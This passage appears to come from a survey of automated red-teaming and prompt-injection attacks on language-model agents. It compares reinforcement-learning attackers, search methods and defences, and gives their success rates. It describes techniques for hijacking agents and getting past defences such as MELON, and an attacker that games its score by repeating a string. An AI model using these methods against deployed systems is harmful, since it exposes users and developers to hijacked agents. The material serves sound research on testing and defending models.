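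| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B:** attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Hijacked after imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B:** attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Hijacked after imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The attacker with more successes doesn't always supply the better training data. PISmith had broken into 68.75% of the practice tasks on Qwen3-4B, about twice as many as RL-Hammer, yet its attacks produced the weaker agent after reinforcement learning. Every agent in the table had training, so the comparison doesn't show that training on attacks is worse than no training.

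The pattern is weaker than "three of four" suggests. On Llama, the collections differed in size by only 7%, and the results by one or two tasks. Only the Qwen comparisons involved a much larger collection, and one went against PISmith by eight tasks while the other went slightly in its favour. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them with an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates reflect known weak spots, not typical use.

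PIPETTE's collection was the largest and gave the best defence in every comparison, so size alone does no harm. The researchers think it did better because it covered more strategies. To estimate coverage, they extracted the strategies in each collection and had a language model rate how well those strategies explained attacks from a separate set, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or declined after the first part of training, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled their texts. A cleaner test would compare a varied and a repetitive collection of equal size from the same attacker.

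Training agents on the attacks by imitation led to fewer hijacked tasks than reinforcement learning in all six comparisons, but it also made the agents less useful. Llama completed 40% of its ordinary tasks before training and only about 16% after imitation on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. This drop may partly explain the fewer hijackings, since an agent that fails to complete most of its tasks is hard to hijack.

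PIPETTE's own defence training tries to avoid this with more precise credit. A single reward for the whole task can't distinguish an agent that obeyed the attacker from one that ignored the attack but gave up too early. During training, however, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection. The program can therefore compute the probability of each token $y$ under the agent's own policy twice, once with an added instruction to ignore the injection and once with an instruction to follow it:

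$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid \text{told to ignore it})}{\pi(y \mid \text{told to follow it})}$$

A token with a probability of 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second gets $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. The program subtracts the batch average, limits the size of the result and adds it to the ordinary advantage. Training then raises the probability of tokens that serve the user's task and lowers the probability of those that serve the attacker. The agent also learns to check whether each planned action serves the user's request.

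After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of its ordinary tasks, up from 61.9%, and Llama completed 41.2%, up from 40.2%. The researchers then tested three models, including two larger ones, against two attackers that could rewrite each injection up to about 250 times. After training, the stronger attacker hijacked GPT-OSS-20B on 10% of the 40 tasks, down from 92.5%, and Qwen3.6-27B on 5%, down from 70%. The attackers used small, four-billion-parameter models to write and judge the injections, and their instructions didn't mention PIPETTE's defence, so a stronger or better-informed attacker might do better.

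## How it compares with other ways of searching

The main alternatives to training a generator use their queries to search directly for text that the black-box model scores highly in each new case. A case is one goal to achieve against one target.

### Searching without a trained generator

In *best-of-N* sampling, a program draws many texts from a language model without training it further, scores them all and keeps the best. This needs only the score, and all the queries can run at once. If one text in 100 works, a few hundred queries will usually find one, and training would hardly be worthwhile. But earlier scores don't affect later attempts, so the thousandth text is no more likely to score highly than the first.

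Evolutionary search keeps a pool of texts, changes or combines some of them, scores the results and keeps the better ones. It should do well when the score rises as a text gets closer to succeeding. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that it becomes essentially a random search when the only feedback is yes or no.

A language model can also revise its own attempts by reading the target's reply, working out what went wrong and writing a new version. PAIR does this over several rounds of conversation. TAP tries several revisions at each step and drops the unpromising ones, so the attempts form a tree. Both methods need replies that give some clue to why an attempt failed, and a model good enough to use them. With both in place, revision should work better than reinforcement learning when there are only a few cases, because a sentence can carry far more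 information than a score.

When the target's parameters are open, a program can use gradients to guide its choice of tokens. GCG, the best-known method of this kind, computes the gradient with respect to the embeddings of a short string, uses it to suggest replacement tokens, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. It should be most useful when the searcher wants an exact output that the target would almost never produce by chance. But GCG takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable, because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the target.

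### Paying once or paying for every case

Reinforcement learning usually pays most of its cost in advance. Suppose that training takes $T$ queries, that the trained generator then needs $g$ queries per case, and that a search without training needs $s$. Training is cheaper overall when the number of cases $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{T}{s - g}$$

If training the generator takes 50,000 queries, and each case then takes 10 queries with the generator or 60 with the search, both methods would take 60,000 queries for 1,000 cases. For 200 cases, reinforcement learning would take 52,000 queries and the search 12,000. For 5,000 cases, reinforcement learning would take 100,000 and the search 300,000.

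The formula assumes that both methods succeed equally often and that the target stays the same. If the developer updates the target and the generator stops working, the searcher has to train it again. But training against a model on the searcher's own machine uses no queries to the real target, so a generator that transfers well can need fewer of those queries than a search by revision, even for the first case. Besides queries to the target, training takes computing time, and a search by revision needs many calls to the model that does the revising.

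Some systems use reinforcement learning without this advantage. AutoInject trains separately on each pair of user task and attack goal, with up to 260 queries per pair, so 1,000 pairs can take 260,000 queries. It is worth using only if it succeeds more often than other searches that use a similar number of queries. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr report that it beat GCG, TAP, random edits and an evolutionary search, and that most of the differences were statistically significant. However, they took the GCG and TAP results from an earlier study and had to write their own version of Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search because the original code wasn't public.

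### PISmith against search

Yin and colleagues directly compared how much effort the two approaches take. They trained PISmith, their version of GRPO for rare rewards, once for all 1,700 cases in 13 benchmarks, while the search methods started afresh on each case. The target was always Meta-SecAlign-8B. One search method, Strategy, rewrites injections using a library of known tricks and then refines them.

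| Method | Training queries | Queries per case | Total queries | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0 | 43.8 | 74,460 | 0.16 |
| TAP | 0 | 48.3 | 82,110 | 0.11 |
| Strategy | 0 | 114.2 | 194,140 | 0.21 |
| Plain GRPO | 15,000 | 10 | 32,000 | 0.05 |
| RL-Hammer | 30,000 | 10 | 47,000 | 0.48 |
| PISmith | 15,000 | 10 | 32,000 | 0.87 |

By the formula above, PISmith becomes cheaper than PAIR after about 440 cases and cheaper than Strategy after about 140. The table is also hard on the trained attackers, because their totals include ten attempts per case while their success rates are for a single attempt. With all ten, PISmith's average rounds to 1.00. Strategy spent over 500 queries for each case it solved, and PISmith about 19, including training. (About half of RL-Hammer's training queries went to an undefended second model, so it sent the defended one no more than PISmith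 did.)

PISmith's lead didn't come from better access to the target or a larger query budget. Every method had access only to the target's outputs and used the same four-billion-parameter model to write attacks, and the searches had more queries in total. PISmith's advantage depended on its remedies for rare rewards, since plain GRPO did worse than all three searches. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats search in general.

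The advantage also depended on a strong defence. Yin and colleagues tested seven other defences with a different target, Qwen3-4B. Strategy matched or beat PISmith's single-attempt success rate on five of them, and with no defence it succeeded on 99% of cases, compared with 92% for PISmith. With ten attempts, PISmith was ahead on all seven. A searcher with a few dozen cases therefore has little reason to train a model against a weak defence.

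A small model may also be bad at revising attacks, which would hold back PAIR and TAP more than it would a trained attacker. Nasr and colleagues used a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in an evolutionary search against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. The search succeeded in 96% of its AgentDojo tests, with a median of 37 queries per success. The tasks and target size differ from those in PISmith's test, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that 0.21 is well below what search can achieve.

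AutoInject's 21.88% against the same 70-billion-parameter model is a fairer comparison because it also comes from AgentDojo. The attackers still differed in more than their method, since AutoInject trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and didn't require access to the target's full output.

### Four kinds of attack on twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, wanted to know whether published defences would survive attackers who adapt to them. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. They describe all their methods as one loop, in which the attacker proposes texts, scores them, selects some and updates its approach. They ran it in four ways:

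- For reinforcement learning, a language model without safety training proposed a text, saw the output and the score, and revised it, for five rounds. It had 32 such sessions per example, and GRPO updated its parameters. It therefore learned to revise, as GPT-Red did later.
- For search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of texts from a pool, using the target's outputs and a critic model's grades from 1 to 10. Each case had a budget of 800 queries. The program kept separate groups of texts and saved the best ones of different lengths and styles, which stops one early success from taking over the pool.
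- For gradients, they ran GCG.
- For human attacks, they held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two defences that rely on training the model. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs, and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard.

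The methods can't be ranked from these results, because Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack they expected to work best on each defence. Only one defence, an optimised protective prompt called RPO, was tested against both reinforcement learning, which succeeded 98% of the time, and gradient-based attacks, which succeeded 96% of the time. None was tested against both reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. Reinforcement learning also had more access to the target, since its score included the probability that the target gave to a chosen string, while evolutionary search mostly used the target's outputs.

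The learning attacker also exploited that probability. In the StruQ tests, it learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it and raised the score without testing the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

The reinforcement learning attacker also received the methods section of each defence's paper. The search attacker used a model to revise its injections, so unlike plain random edits, it could make use of a description of the defence. It had succeeded 76% of the time against MELON, which runs the defended model a second time on a harmless task and compares its actions. After the revising model was told how MELON works, it wrote injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

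The comparison between people and search is more direct, since both faced the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares the combined efforts of up to several hundred people with a single run of the search, whose results vary a lot between runs. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Extending the run would probably not have helped much, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help.

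In OpenAI's later test of GPT-Red, on other scenarios and a newer target, the trained attacker did far better than people.

### Learning from words instead of scores

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that reducing a rollout to a single number wastes most of what it could teach. If a program fails to compile, for example, the error message may name the faulty line, but a policy gradient sees only a reward of zero. GEPA improves the prompts of a language-model system by revision:

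1. It picks a prompt from a pool and runs the system on a few training examples.
2. It collects the system's reasoning and outputs, the scores, and any written feedback, such as error messages.
3. A language model reads all this, diagnoses the problems and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a separate validation set.

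They compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task.

| Task | Score before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Getting outside help without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
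| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Other mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and scored about six points higher on average across all six. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" counts only the 678 rollouts that GEPA needed to find its best prompt for the instruction-following task. GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO in total, and most of GEPA's rollouts were for validation rather than finding improvements.

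The comparison between GEPA and GRPO doesn't test reinforcement learning as a way to search for prompts, because GRPO changed the parameters of the model that did the task and not its prompts. GEPA, which changed only the prompts, also received written feedback that GRPO didn't get. A direct test would use GRPO to train a second model to write the prompts, with the same feedback in that model's input.

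GEPA's advantage probably depends on how informative the feedback is. If a chatbot refuses every attack in the same words, its replies show little more than whether an attack worked. Mathematics may be a milder case of uninformative feedback, since GEPA's gains there were smaller and GRPO outperformed it on AIME.

Search by revision can also get stuck on one solution, much as a policy does. When Agrawal and colleagues always revised the prompt with the best average score, the search found one improvement and then used its remaining rollouts on failed attempts to refine it. GEPA instead chooses which prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one validation example, and favours those that do best on many. On four of the tasks, this raised the average gain from 6.1 points to 12.4.

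They also reversed the score to search for a prompt that hurts performance. The search had to keep the task's instructions intact but could add irrelevant facts. It found a single instruction that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems from 76% to 10%. The model could still do mathematics, but in most of its responses it copied the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of giving an answer. The test was small and didn't include a reinforcement-learning attacker for comparison, but it shows that revision alone can find the kind of odd failure red-teamers look for.

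### New goals

A trained generator takes little computation per case only if it works on cases it wasn't trained on. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether their attacker could do this. A larger model turned each goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a marking scheme, which gave 36,220 training inputs. The researchers kept some goals out of training, mainly ones that ordinary safety classifiers cover poorly.

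Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.9% to 85% on new inputs for the training goals, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on unseen goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unseen goals even though it had done worse in validation.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring. A language model scored the familiar goals with the same kind of marking scheme as in training, while fixed programs scored the unseen ones. On some unseen goals both attackers scored zero because the larger model had altered the goal so much that the attacks no longer matched what the program checked. There were also signs of overfitting, since three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, while success on some unseen goals peaked earlier.

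### New targets

Deng and colleagues found in 2022 that their trained prompts worked on other language models, but attacks on newer models transfer much less evenly. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot to write messages that get an AI agent to use its tools in ways it would normally refuse. The attacker has no tools, and a program checks whether the agent took the forbidden action. Slingshot trained on 70 tasks against two versions of the agent, one of them told to be vigilant. This setup resembles RL-Hammer's pairing of an easy target with a hard one.

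Slingshot raised the success rate of a single attempt from 1.7% to 67.0% on 41 held-out tasks. The baseline was best-of-N sampling from the untrained attacker, which was instructed to use deception. On the tasks where the baseline succeeded at all, it needed an average of 52.3 attempts for its first success, compared with 1.3 for Slingshot. Training took 156 GPU-hours.

The test favoured training in two ways. Nellessen and Kachman selected the 41 tasks because the untrained attacker nearly always failed on them. They also produced the full set by changing names and wording in a smaller handwritten set, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks.

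Slingshot also gained less from repeated attempts than one would expect from its 67% success rate. If every task had that chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would solve practically all of them. Ten attempts actually solved 80.4%, so the trained attacker failed almost every time on about a fifth of the tasks.

The attacker settled on short commands of about 70 tokens, written more like instructions to a computer than conversation, although the researchers had expected it to learn elaborate persuasion. An attacker limited to one message peaked at 73.1% during training, and one with up to three messages at 77.4%, so conversation added little. The one-message version kept its attacks short despite having room for much longer ones. Nellessen and Kachman then tried it on other models without further training. The "plain request" column shows results for the untrained attacker, given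 only a neutral description of the goal.

| Agent's model | Plain request | Untrained attacker | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (used in training) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

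The 56.0% on Gemini overstates the transfer, because a plain request already worked 40.7% of the time. Even the larger model from the Qwen family resisted most attacks. Training made the attacker worse on GPT-5 Nano, where Slingshot solved 3.1% of the tasks with ten attempts and the untrained attacker solved 15.4%. An attacker that has converged on one style keeps using it even when a new target resists it, whereas samples from an untrained model still vary.

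Some attacks transfer more consistently. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) describes DialTree, whose attacker trains only against a Llama model with one billion parameters. During training, it tries several continuations at each turn of a conversation, and a program drops those that go off topic. On 200 unseen harmful requests, its success rate averaged 82.7% against six closed models, including 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet, and 80.2% against six open ones. On the same two groups, PAIR averaged 12.8% and 22.3%, TAP 18.2% and 26.6%, and GCG 7.4% and 17.3%. GCG can't compute gradients for a closed model, so its attacks on those had to be generated using other models.

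DialTree's attacker can adapt to a new target's replies over five turns, which may explain why it transferred much better than Slingshot's single messages. It also began by imitating 397 prepared conversations, so it had a wider range of approaches before reinforcement learning started. The tests also differed, because Slingshot had to make an agent carry out an exact action, while DialTree only had to get its target to produce harmful text.
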